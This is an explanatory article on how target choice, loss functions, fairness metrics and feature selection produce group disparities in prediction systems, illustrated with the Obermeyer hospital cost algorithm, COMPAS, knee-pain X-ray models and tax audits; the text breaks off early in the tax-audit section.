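# How the choice of metric and modelling assumptions biases AI systems even when the training data are diverse

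## The choices that turn a problem into a prediction task

Algorithmic bias means that a computer system treats some groups of people systematically worse than others. The most familiar explanation is the training data, the past examples from which a machine-learning system derives its rules. If a collection of face photographs contains few dark-skinned women, software trained on it will tend to make more mistakes about them. But people also decide what the system should predict, how much each kind of mistake counts, what score makes the system good enough to use, and what to assume about the people it will be used on. These decisions can produce group disparities even when the data contain plenty of examples from every group. A group disparity is a difference between groups in how often a system selects people, how often it makes mistakes about them, or how they fare afterwards.

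### From a purpose to a decision

Suppose a health system wants software to choose patients for 500 places in an extra-care programme, in which nurses call patients at home and help them keep up with treatment. The programme is meant to help the patients who need it most. This leaves a choice open, because the sickest patients are not always the ones a nurse could help most.

Need for care is the construct, the quality that the decision is meant to be based on. Hospital databases don't record it directly, so the designers pick a target, a recorded quantity that they will train a model to predict. The target might be the number of hospital admissions next year, the number of active chronic illnesses, or the cost of next year's treatment. Any of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct, and it may fit some groups better than others. Suresh and Guttag (2019),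 in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give the example of a diagnosis, which often stands in for having a disease although doctors miss some diseases more often in some groups. A model trained on diagnoses would rate undiagnosed patients as healthy, and a check against the same records would count those predictions as correct.

The team then chooses the inputs, or features, such as age, past visits and laboratory results, and the kind of model, such as a weighted sum or a large neural network. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) gives an example of how the choice of model limits what can be learned from any amount of data. If the true relation between two quantities is y = x², but the model can only fit straight lines, y = Ax + B, its predictions stay wrong however many examples it gets. This restriction is a modelling assumption, something treated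 as true without being learned from the data. Other assumptions are harder to spot. Predicting next year's admissions assumes that one year is the right horizon. Many training methods assume that data points are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and gives no information about the others.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make some quantity, the objective, as small as possible; engineers also call it the loss function. A common one is mean squared error. For each of n patients, take the actual number of admissions yᵢ, subtract the predicted number ŷᵢ, square the difference, and average:

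(1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

This formula contains value judgements. Squaring the errors makes a prediction that is off by four admissions count as much as sixteen that are each off by one. Averaging gives every patient the same weight, so a group that makes up 5% of patients supplies 5% of the terms. The formula also penalises a prediction that is too low as much as one that is too high by the same amount, although a patient who wrongly misses out on care may lose more than the programme loses by caring for a patient who did not need it.

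After training, the team judges the model by an evaluation metric, such as accuracy on records held out of training. The metric need not match the training objective, and different people may prefer different metrics. Suresh and Guttag note that loan applicants worry about wrongful refusals, while lenders worry about unpaid loans. The model gives each patient a score, but the programme needs a yes or a no, so someone must then set a threshold, such as a fixed score or the 500th name on the list. Finally, a doctor or administrator acts on the list or overrules it.

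In *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) identify four places where technical choices can introduce bias: measuring the inputs, selecting features and a class of models, determining the labels (the recorded values of the target), and tuning the model towards an objective. Their example of a measurement choice is Netflix's switch from five-star ratings to likes. The switch may have made rating easier, but it also changed how the system represented each viewer's taste and therefore what it recommended.

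### Statistical bias and unfair disparity

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average, whether or not the error is unfair to anyone. If the extra-care model predicted one admission too few for every patient, it would be biased in this sense, but the order of the list would not change and the same 500 people would get places. Conversely, a model may predict treatment costs without statistical bias in either of two groups, yet rank patients in one group below equally sick patients in the other because the first group has long received less treatment than it needed.

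*Bias in the Machine* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2026) defines bias as a deviation from accuracy or neutrality, and unfairness as a judgement that some disadvantage is unjust. It argues that people who conflate the two end up treating fairness as something to compute. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) defines bias more broadly, as any violation of a symmetry that matters in the context. Such a violation may be objectionable because it makes the system inaccurate, distributes something unfairly, or breaks a rule of sound reasoning. On either account, a disparity between groups needs explaining but does not by itself show that the system is unfair. For example, an extra-care programme that picks far more eighty-year-olds than thirty-year-olds has a large disparity by age, but few people would object to it.

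### What diverse data can and cannot do

Suresh and Guttag contrast two hypothetical projects. In the first, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that it had too few examples of women's heart attacks, so she collects more and retrains it, and its performance for women improves. In the second, a co-worker builds a model that rates applicants for laboratory jobs from their CVs, using scores that human assessors gave earlier candidates. It rates women lower. He also collects many more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve, because the assessors marked women down in the new examples too. Formally, one function determines who enters the dataset and another turns the quality being measured into a recorded label. Collecting more examples changes who enters but leaves the labelling as it was.

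Their full list has seven sources of harm. Historical bias comes from an unjust world, even if the data record it perfectly. Representation bias comes from samples that leave people out, measurement bias from features and labels that are poor proxies, and aggregation bias from fitting one model to groups that need different ones. Learning bias arises when a modelling choice, such as the objective, widens gaps in performance. Evaluation bias arises when unrepresentative test data or a narrow metric hides those gaps, and deployment bias when people use a system for a purpose its designers didn't intend. Adding examples from missing groups directly addresses representation bias. It also helps against evaluation bias if the test data lacked those groups. It helps only sometimes, or not at all, against the other sources.

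More diverse data measurably helps when the problem is missing examples. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real and fake videos of people talking, compared fake-video detectors trained on sets that each had 2,371 real and 2,372 fake videos but differed in demographic mix. Detectors trained on the balanced sets generally caught fakes better and had smaller gaps between groups. The smallest gap among them was still 5.56% on a measure of unequal error rates.

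*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compared models trained on three photograph collections to classify faces by gender. The model trained on UTKFace classified 55% of Black women correctly, compared with 65% for FairFace and 72% for BalancedFace, which was designed to be balanced. For White women, accuracy fell from 83% to about 79%, so the gap narrowed partly because the model did worse on White women. The collections also differ in ways other than balance, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with videos.

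Other results show no simple link between a group's share of the data and how well a model does on it. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), researchers trained models to predict age, sex and self-reported race from images of tissue. Balanced training moved the average score for race from 0.662 to 0.644, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and largely kept the order of the groups. The models recognised White patients less well than Black patients, even though White patients supplied more training cases. Because the models don't make diagnoses, this result is only weak evidence about care. Arriagada-Bruneau describes a case closer to a real decision, in which Degelin and colleagues studied systems that recommend research grants using the language model BERT. The systems disadvantaged Black lead researchers even after the team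 had balanced the data and removed explicit identity markers.

Balancing a dataset on one attribute can also unbalance it on another. Bridewell and colleagues imagine a team that has too few low-income households in its data and adds a convenient sample from a single region. The dataset now has enough low-income households, but the model has learned what low income looks like in that region and will fail elsewhere.

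### The dispute over data and design

In June 2020 people shared an image in which software for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man's face. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", according to The Gradient, and added that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, rejected the idea that bias comes only from data. LeCun later said he had left out other sources of bias because tweets are short, according to VentureBeat.

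The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted by Bridewell and colleagues, puts the view more strongly. He writes that learning algorithms are complex formulas that contain no knowledge of race or gender, and can no more be racist than y = ax + b can. He is partly right, since a general-purpose learning procedure doesn't refer to any group until someone gives it data, and nobody could have predicted the altered picture of Obama from the training code alone.

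Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that a rule can be harmless in the abstract but discriminate when applied to a particular task. She gives an example that doesn't involve machine learning. For the 2020/2021 school year, Toronto-area boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. Because the boards were slow to hire enough teachers, pupils at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks for lessons. Most pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names was complete and accurate, so better data would not have prevented the problem.

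In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, Hooker (2021) accepts that skewed data cause harm but argues that a machine learning model does more than pass the skew along. Part of her argument is that skewed data are hard to repair. To re-sample or re-weight a dataset effectively, a team must know in advance which attributes cause the trouble and have complete labels for those attributes and all their possible proxies. Teams seldom have both for large collections of images, text or video.

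Engineers accept that the architecture, the loss function and settings such as the length of training affect a model's accuracy on test data. Hooker argues that these choices also affect which examples the model gets right. She compares training to building a house from a fixed stock of bricks, where a bigger living room means smaller rooms elsewhere. When designers prioritise small size or privacy, the model loses accuracy mainly on rare kinds of example, which often coincide with minority groups. She also cites work showing that models learn rare and difficult examples late in training, so a team that stops early to save time loses more accuracy on them than on common ones.

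Most of Hooker's evidence involves data in which some group is already scarce. It supports the claim that design widens a gap better than the claim that design alone can open one, and she describes overall harm as a product of both data and design. In a reply to LeCun reported by Synced (2020), Google research scientist David Ha made the related point that as long as researchers measure progress on biased data, the systems they develop will have those biases built into their assumptions. Data influence design in this way because researchers keep the methods that score well.

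### Holding the data fixed

LeCun's remark about Senegal describes an experiment in which the system stays the same and the data change. A different result would show that data matter, but not that design is irrelevant. Testing the effect of design requires a fixed-data test, in which researchers keep the data the same, change one design choice, and check whether the disparity between groups changes. If it does, that choice affects the disparity on those data. The records stay the same even when the design change is a new target, which means predicting a different column of them. Two training runs with identical settings can differ by chance, so a careful test repeats each setting several times. Finding an effect does not rule out other causes, including the data, or show which of the two settings is fairer.

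Stinson takes an example from Ghadiri and colleagues. The k-means algorithm sorts points into k clusters by placing k centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Suppose a large group of 100 people lies on a line, with 50 at position 0 and 50 at position 10, and a small group of 5 people is at position 25. With two centres, the total is smallest when they are at 0 and about 11.4. The average squared distance is then 0.9 for the large group and 186 for the small one. If only the objective changes, so that the algorithm minimises the average of whichever group is worse off, centres at 5 and 25 become a best solution. The averages are then 25 for the large group and 0 for the small one.

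In the same example, the small group's disadvantage depends on both the data and the objective. With fifteen people at position 25 instead of five, the original objective would give the group its own centre. Changing the objective instead would also remove the disadvantage.

*One Model Many Scores* (2023) reports a much larger exercise of this kind. The researchers varied decisions such as the cut-off, the type of model, the features to exclude and the treatment of income, and obtained 61,440 values of the equalized odds difference, which compares error rates between groups. The values ranged from 0, where the error rates match, to 1, the largest possible difference. Some combinations of these decisions may be ones that no team would deploy. The effect of one decision also depended on the others, so a single before-and-after comparison may not hold for a system with different settings.

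### Why the measures of disparity conflict

To find out whether a disparity has moved, a team has to choose how to measure it. Take the extra-care tool again, and call a patient positive if the event it predicts, say an emergency admission within a year, does happen. The share of positives in a group is the group's base rate, p. The common measures are these:

- Selection rate: the share of a group that the tool flags. Dividing it by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio, and US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.
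- True positive rate (TPR): the share of positives that the tool flags. The false negative rate is the share it misses.
- False positive rate (FPR): the share of negatives that the tool flags.
- Positive predictive value (PPV): the share of flagged people who turn out positive.
- Calibration: of the people with a score of 30%, about 30% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score, within each group.

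It would be natural to ask for equality on all of them. When base rates differ, that is impossible outside special cases, and the arithmetic is short. A group of N people contains pN positives, and the tool flags pN · TPR of them. These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so the wrong flags number pN · TPR · (1−PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1−p)N negatives gives the relation that Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out:

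FPR = p/(1−p) · (1−PPV)/PPV · TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The following example uses two groups of 1,000, with PPV and TPR both at 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives (base rate) | 500 (0.5) | 250 (0.25) |
| Positives flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Negatives flagged | 100 | 50 |
| All negatives | 500 | 750 |
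| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |

The tool finds positives equally well in both groups, and its flags are right equally often in both. But a negative in group A is three times as likely to be flagged as a negative in group B. If the team raised group B's false positive rate to 20% to match group A's, the tool would wrongly flag 150 negatives in group B. Even if it then caught all 250 positives there, only 62.5% of its flags in group B would be right, compared with 80% in group A.

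Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. The news organisation ProPublica had objected that the tool made different errors for the two groups, and it did. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants, and the false negative rates were 28% and 48%. Those figures imply that the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of defendants with high scores who reoffended, was about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. The tool's defenders were therefore also right that a high score meant much the same thing for both groups. Chouldechova treats equal PPV as a consequence of calibration, but a calibrated score can have different PPVs if one group has more people far above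 the threshold. In these data, both calibration and equal PPV hold approximately.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a corresponding result for scores without a threshold. They require calibration within each group, the same average score for positives in both groups, and the same average score for negatives. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. To see why, let positives in both groups have an average score of u and negatives an average score of v. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p·u + (1−p)·v = p, which rearranges to (1−p)·v = p·(1−u). Two different values of p can satisfy this with the same u and v only if v = 0 and u = 1, which is perfect prediction. Similarly, the conditions can hold approximately only if the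 base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The proof does not depend on how diverse the data are, or on whether software or a judge assigns the scores.

Designers therefore have to decide which inequality to accept, and that depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. When a high score leads to higher bail or a longer sentence, a false positive does serious harm. In the extra-care programme, someone flagged by mistake gets a call from a nurse, while someone who is wrongly passed over gets no extra help, which is a good reason to look at the true positive rate first.

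The base rates depend on the choice of target. Tools such as COMPAS use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. Suresh and Guttag point out that police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the same conduct is more likely to end in an arrest there. A different target would give different base rates, which would change the size of the conflict between the measures.

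## Predicting a stand-in for what matters

A model can predict its target perfectly and still treat groups unequally. This happens when the target follows the construct more closely in one group than in another. Suppose the health system in the extra-care example picks patients by predicted cost. Suppose also that a patient's cost next year is the amount of care the patient needs multiplied by the share of that care the patient manages to get:

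cost = need × access

Suppose patients in group A get all the care they need, so their access is 1.0. Patients in group B get 70% of the care they need because they live further from clinics or can't take time off work, so their access is 0.7. The programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least 10, in thousands of dollars. Dividing that threshold by access gives the need required for admission, which is 10/1.0 = 10 in group A and 10/0.7 ≈ 14.3 in group B. A patient with a need of 12 costs 12 in group A and is admitted, while an equally sick patient in group B costs 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 and is not.

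This calculation assumes a model that makes no errors, and the result doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. Adding a million records from group B would only give the model more evidence that a group B patient with a need of 12 costs 8.4.

Common checks for bias can miss the problem. The model passes a calibration check on cost, because patients with a predicted cost of 10 do cost 10 in either group. Comparing selection rates reveals the problem only sometimes. If need ranges evenly from 0 to 20 in both groups, the programme admits 50% of group A and 29% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.57. But if group B is sicker, with need ranging evenly from 0 to 28.6, the programme admits half of each group and the impact ratio is 1, even though a patient from group B still has to be 43% sicker than one from group A to get in.

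*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between the recorded label and the construct, where the mismatch differs between groups. The difference between groups matters because if access were 0.7 for everyone, cost would understate every patient's need by the same proportion, and the programme could correct for this by lowering its threshold to 7. Lowering the threshold for group B alone would also work in the example, but in practice hospitals don't record access, and it varies within groups as well as between them.

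### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known real case involves a commercial product that health systems used to find patients for high-risk care management, a programme much like the extra-care one in this example. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Outsiders can seldom examine a commercial algorithm, but this team had its inputs, target and scores, as well as data on the patients' later health.

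The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were insured and in risk-based contracts, under which a provider bears part of the financial risk of its patients' care. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Each year the algorithm gave every patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

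The team compared Black and White patients with the same score and found that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Based on laboratory results and vital signs, Black patients were also sicker at equal scores, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a gap that earlier research links to a 30% difference in mortality.

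However, the scores were close to calibrated across the two groups for cost, which the algorithm had been trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both findings can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency care and dialysis. Their average costs were still higher overall, at $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker, so the gap appears only when equally ill patients are compared. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty contributes to the gap by making care harder to reach, even for people with insurance, because of transport, work and childcare. They suggest that race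 can also affect how patients and doctors interact, and cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

To estimate how many places this affected, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital enrolled patients this way, and none could have done so exactly, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year that the score was supposed to predict.

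Even the original 17.7% was higher than the Black share of the records, 11.9%. The algorithm therefore selected Black patients at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients, so an impact ratio would not have shown that it was passing over sicker Black patients.

The problem came from treating a forecast of cost as a forecast of need. Poverty and discrimination had shaped the costs, but nothing in the study suggests that the cost records were wrong, and a finance department forecasting next year's spending would have had little reason to object to the model. Obermeyer and colleagues point to similar substitutions elsewhere, such as hiring tools that predict supervisors' ratings. Tax agencies face the same kind of choice when they decide what an audit model should predict.

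### Retraining on other targets

The team then trained three new models on the same patients and in the same way, again leaving out race, and changed only the target. One model predicted total cost, and another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted health, measured by the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Each model then ranked patients whose records were not used to train it. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each ranking.

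| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models perform similarly by the usual standards of prediction. The patients picked by the chronic-conditions model account for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those picked by the model trained on cost. But the share of patients picked who are Black is nearly twice as high with the chronic-conditions model. A team that compared the models only on predictive performance would see modest differences and could easily choose the easiest target to obtain, which in insurance claims is cost.

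The Black share is still well below the 46.5% in the simulation, at least partly because the simulation used patients' actual conditions during the year, whereas a model has to predict them.

Human review corrected little of the bias. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, which is not a statistically significant difference (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

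The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the manufacturer's inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The result is strong evidence that the target caused most of the measured disparity, but the experiment used past records, so it does not show what happened to patients after any hospital adopted the new score.

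Predicting total cost had some justification, because care management is meant partly to save money and a health system could reasonably expect to save most on its most expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this but note that the programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. By that reasoning, avoidable cost suits even the financial aim better than total cost, and predicting it instead raises the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%.

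### Whether counted illnesses have the same fault

*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) calls the number of chronic diseases a natural alternative to cost where need matters most. The review also notes that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can misclassify patients. The count also leaves out undiagnosed illness, which is more common in some groups than in others. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) attributes such gaps in diagnosis to poor care and barriers to access. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* adds that clinicians' judgement and a shortage of resources can affect which diagnoses are recorded.

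The new target therefore has the same structure as the old one, with detection in place of access:

recorded conditions = actual conditions × detection

As an invented example, suppose clinicians detect 95% of conditions in group A and 80% in group B, and the programme admits anyone with five recorded conditions. Patients then need about 5.3 actual conditions to get in if they are in group A, and 6.3 if they are in group B. A patient from group B must be 19% sicker, compared with 43% under the cost target. Counting conditions is better than predicting cost if detection differs less between groups than spending does. That seems likely for many chronic illnesses, since a single visit can be enough to diagnose diabetes, while treating it properly takes years of visits. It is less likely for conditions that only a specialist or an expensive scan can identify.

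*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* distinguishes between these two faults. Cost is a different concept from need, whereas a count of conditions that misses undiagnosed ones measures the right concept poorly. Better diagnosis would correct the count, but cost would still not measure need even if it were recorded perfectly.

The laboratory results in the 2019 study are a partial check on the condition counts. A blood sugar reading doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion, although the patient has to take the test. Some instruments are also biased. Pulse oximeters, for example, estimate blood oxygen through the skin and are less accurate for some racial groups. Both the laboratory results and the counts showed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores. If Black patients also had more undiagnosed illness, the real gap was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. But the comparison of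 retrained models used only recorded costs and conditions, so it can't show how many patients with undiagnosed illness a model trained on the new target would miss.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested the same three kinds of target with a method called AEquity. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses records and then reconstructs them, on 1,024 patients balanced by race. They measured how quickly its errors shrink as the sample grows, and used this to estimate how many records the network needs to learn the patterns in a group. If this number differs between Black and White patients in the high-risk category, the category probably contains different kinds of patients in the two groups.

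With total cost as the target, the estimates for high-risk patients differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, or about 39% more records for one group than for the other. With chronic conditions as the target, the researchers could not distinguish the difference from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). This supports the switch away from cost but provides little evidence about undiagnosed illness, because the method compares only what is in the records.

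### Predicting patients' own pain

A team can avoid some of these problems by recording something closer to what it wants to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues (2021) as one example of a better target that reduced racial inequity.

Doctors often grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays on the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the grades may miss physical damage. Which explanation doctors accept affects treatment, because surgery and physical therapy address problems inside the knee.

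Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays, mainly to predict each patient's own pain score instead of the radiologist's grade. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. Among these patients, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Adjusting instead for the network's score reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so that score accounted for 43%.

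Since the network received only the image, this suggests that much of the unexplained pain has a physical cause that the standard grades don't capture. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, which it couldn't have done just by detecting race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. The team could not determine which features of the knee the network relied on, and the network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

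The choice of measure could affect who gets an operation. Under a rule requiring both severe pain and severe arthritis, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify for possible knee replacement if severity were measured by the grade, and 22% if it were measured by the network's score. The researchers simulated this rule and did not observe surgeons' decisions.

To test how much the diversity of the data mattered, the team also retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on diverse sets of the same size. The network trained without Black patients still reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while those trained on diverse data reduced it 4.9 times as much on average. In this case, changing the target helped even when the training data were unrepresentative, and diverse data roughly doubled the benefit.

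An advantage of this target is that the pain scores came from a survey of research participants, so unlike most hospital records, they did not depend on whether someone had managed to see a doctor about the pain.

### Why extra features can make predictions worse

When a team has no better target than a biased proxy, giving the model more information to compensate can backfire. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain why, using the example of arrest as a proxy for crime.

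Suppose two people were each arrested twice last year, one in a heavily policed neighbourhood where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and the other in a lightly policed one where a quarter do. Suppose also that people in both neighbourhoods commit six offences a year on average, and that a person's number of offences next year will be halfway between last year's number and that average.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
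|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score, 2.125 arrests. Adding the neighbourhood improves its predictions of arrests, the proxy, but makes its scores a worse guide to offending, because the person who will probably commit fewer offences now gets the higher score.

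The general result compares two models that predict the proxy as well as their features allow. One has all the features and the other leaves some out. Measured against the true outcome, the larger model's mean squared error minus the smaller model's is:

V − 2C

Here V is the average variance that the extra features add to the predictions for people who are alike on the other features. C is the average covariance, among such people, between the larger model's predictions and the true outcome. V is never negative, so whenever C is zero or negative, any change that the extra features make to the predictions increases the error. In the example V is about 0.14 and C is −0.375, so the error rises by 0.89. A simpler test applies when a single extra feature enters the model linearly. Including it increases the error if, among people who are alike on the other features, higher values of it go with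 higher values of the proxy but lower values of the true outcome, or the reverse.

The conventional advice to use all available data still holds when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features. It is hard to know when this is the case, because a team can calculate a feature's correlation with the proxy but usually can't observe the true outcome.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues demonstrate this with the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a US county. They had data on actual rearrests but had to simulate the offences. Leaving out location gave better predictions of offending if they assumed that, among people of the same age with the same number of arrests, those arrested in heavily policed areas offend less. Including location gave better predictions if they assumed that those people offend more, by a large enough margin. The researchers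 could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was right.

The extra-care example works similarly. Suppose groups A and B are equally large at every level of need, and the model's only input is current health, which in this example reveals need exactly. For patients with a need of 12, it predicts a cost of 10.2, the average of 12 and 8.4. Its prediction is always 0.85 times need, so patients in both groups qualify at a need of about 11.8. If the team adds last year's cost as a feature, the model can separate patients with good access from those with poor access. Its cost predictions become exact, and the unequal thresholds of 10 and 14.3 return.

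Real health records are less tidy, but they show the same pattern. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost, using the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, a synthetic version that protects patients' privacy. The larger model used 150 features, and the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients. The comparison again measured success by recorded disease, so it too misses undiagnosed illness.

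The theorem gives no practical way to choose which features to drop when the true outcome is unknown. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose keeping only features that experts consider relevant to the construct. They worked with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as the truth and created biased targets by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting an average of b points from women's.

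They first trained models on text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. The team left out gender as a feature, but a model could still recover it from the embeddings almost perfectly. They then compared predictions for male-presenting and female-presenting versions of the same application, with names, pronouns and similar cues changed. The estimated gap in favour of the male version was:

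−0.64 + 2b × 0.91

With b = 1, the male version of an application therefore scores about 1.2 points higher. The 0.91 measures how strongly the altered cues change the apparent gender of the applicant. If the features carried no information about gender, that number would be zero and this form of label bias could not affect the scores through them.

The proposed alternative replaces the embeddings with hundreds of specific items, such as past courses, grades and work experience, which a language model scores for each application. Models trained on these items reduced the disparities between groups and selected better-qualified students, judged by the original scores. The researchers could measure how well the remedy worked because they had added the bias themselves. Bias in real admissions decisions may be less regular.

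The −0.64 in the formula means that the embedding model favoured women even when no bias was added to the target (b = 0). Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something relevant to admission that was correlated with gender, so the model used gender cues as a substitute. Models with a broader set of features showed almost no such bias. Isley and colleagues offer the same possible explanation for an Amazon hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", a failure usually blamed on biased past decisions. Removing a feature can therefore remove a route for label bias or create a new bias, depending on whether the feature carries information about the construct.

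### Cost as a target in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 cost was the industry's standard target. The Society of Actuaries had judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a June 2026 review, reports that researchers still often measure health by medical spending or by how frequently people use services. The review does not count the commercial products that predict cost today, so the share of health systems that still choose patients by predicted cost is uncertain.

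Cost also appears in a recent test of whether AI models can design prediction tasks themselves. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for risk models in child welfare, health care and employment. The health care task was to find patients for care management. The recorded outcome was cost, which the researchers acknowledge is an imperfect proxy for need.

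They tested for a different fault in the target, which they call decision dependency. Patients who were in a care programme last year may have cost less because the programme helped them. A model trained on their costs can then rate similar patients as low-risk, so those patients miss out on the help that kept costs down. To decide who needs the programme, a team should predict what patients would cost without it. One way to do this is to train only on patients who were not enrolled, provided enrolled and unenrolled patients with the same recorded features are otherwise comparable.

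Without guidance, none of the 180 health care responses from the six older models dealt with the problem, and only 3 of 150 from the five newer ones did. Another 60 of the newer models' responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt described in plain language how the programme affects costs and how the predictions would be used, the newer models produced suitable code 99% of the time. The experiment did not test whether a model would object to cost as a measure of need.

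The answer to that question could affect many future systems, because analysts tend to accept an AI agent's suggestions about what to measure. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their agent had been told to favour.

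## Changing the form of the prediction task: tax audits

In the health care case, researchers changed the disparity by having a model predict illness instead of cost. Designers can also keep the subject of the prediction and change its form. A tax agency can train a model to predict whether a person has underreported their tax, a yes-or-no task called classification. The model can instead predict how many dollars the person has underreported, which is called regression, and the agency can also divide that amount by the cost of finding it. Each choice leads the agency to audit different people.

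The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has used classification models to help choose returns for audit since the 1970s. Audits are a burden even for honest taxpayers. They take time and cause stress, and the IRS often holds back a refund until the audit ends, which is hard on people who need the money for rent or car repairs.

### Random audits as a test

Ordinary audit records are a poor basis for comparing objectives, because they cover only returns that the IRS already had some reason to check. If the IRS rarely audits consultants, its records will contain few consultants who underpaid, however many actually did. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The IRS also runs a research programme that avoids this problem by choosing taxpayers at random and checking their returns almost line by line. The programme samples some kinds of taxpayer more heavily than others,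 and statistical weights correct for this.

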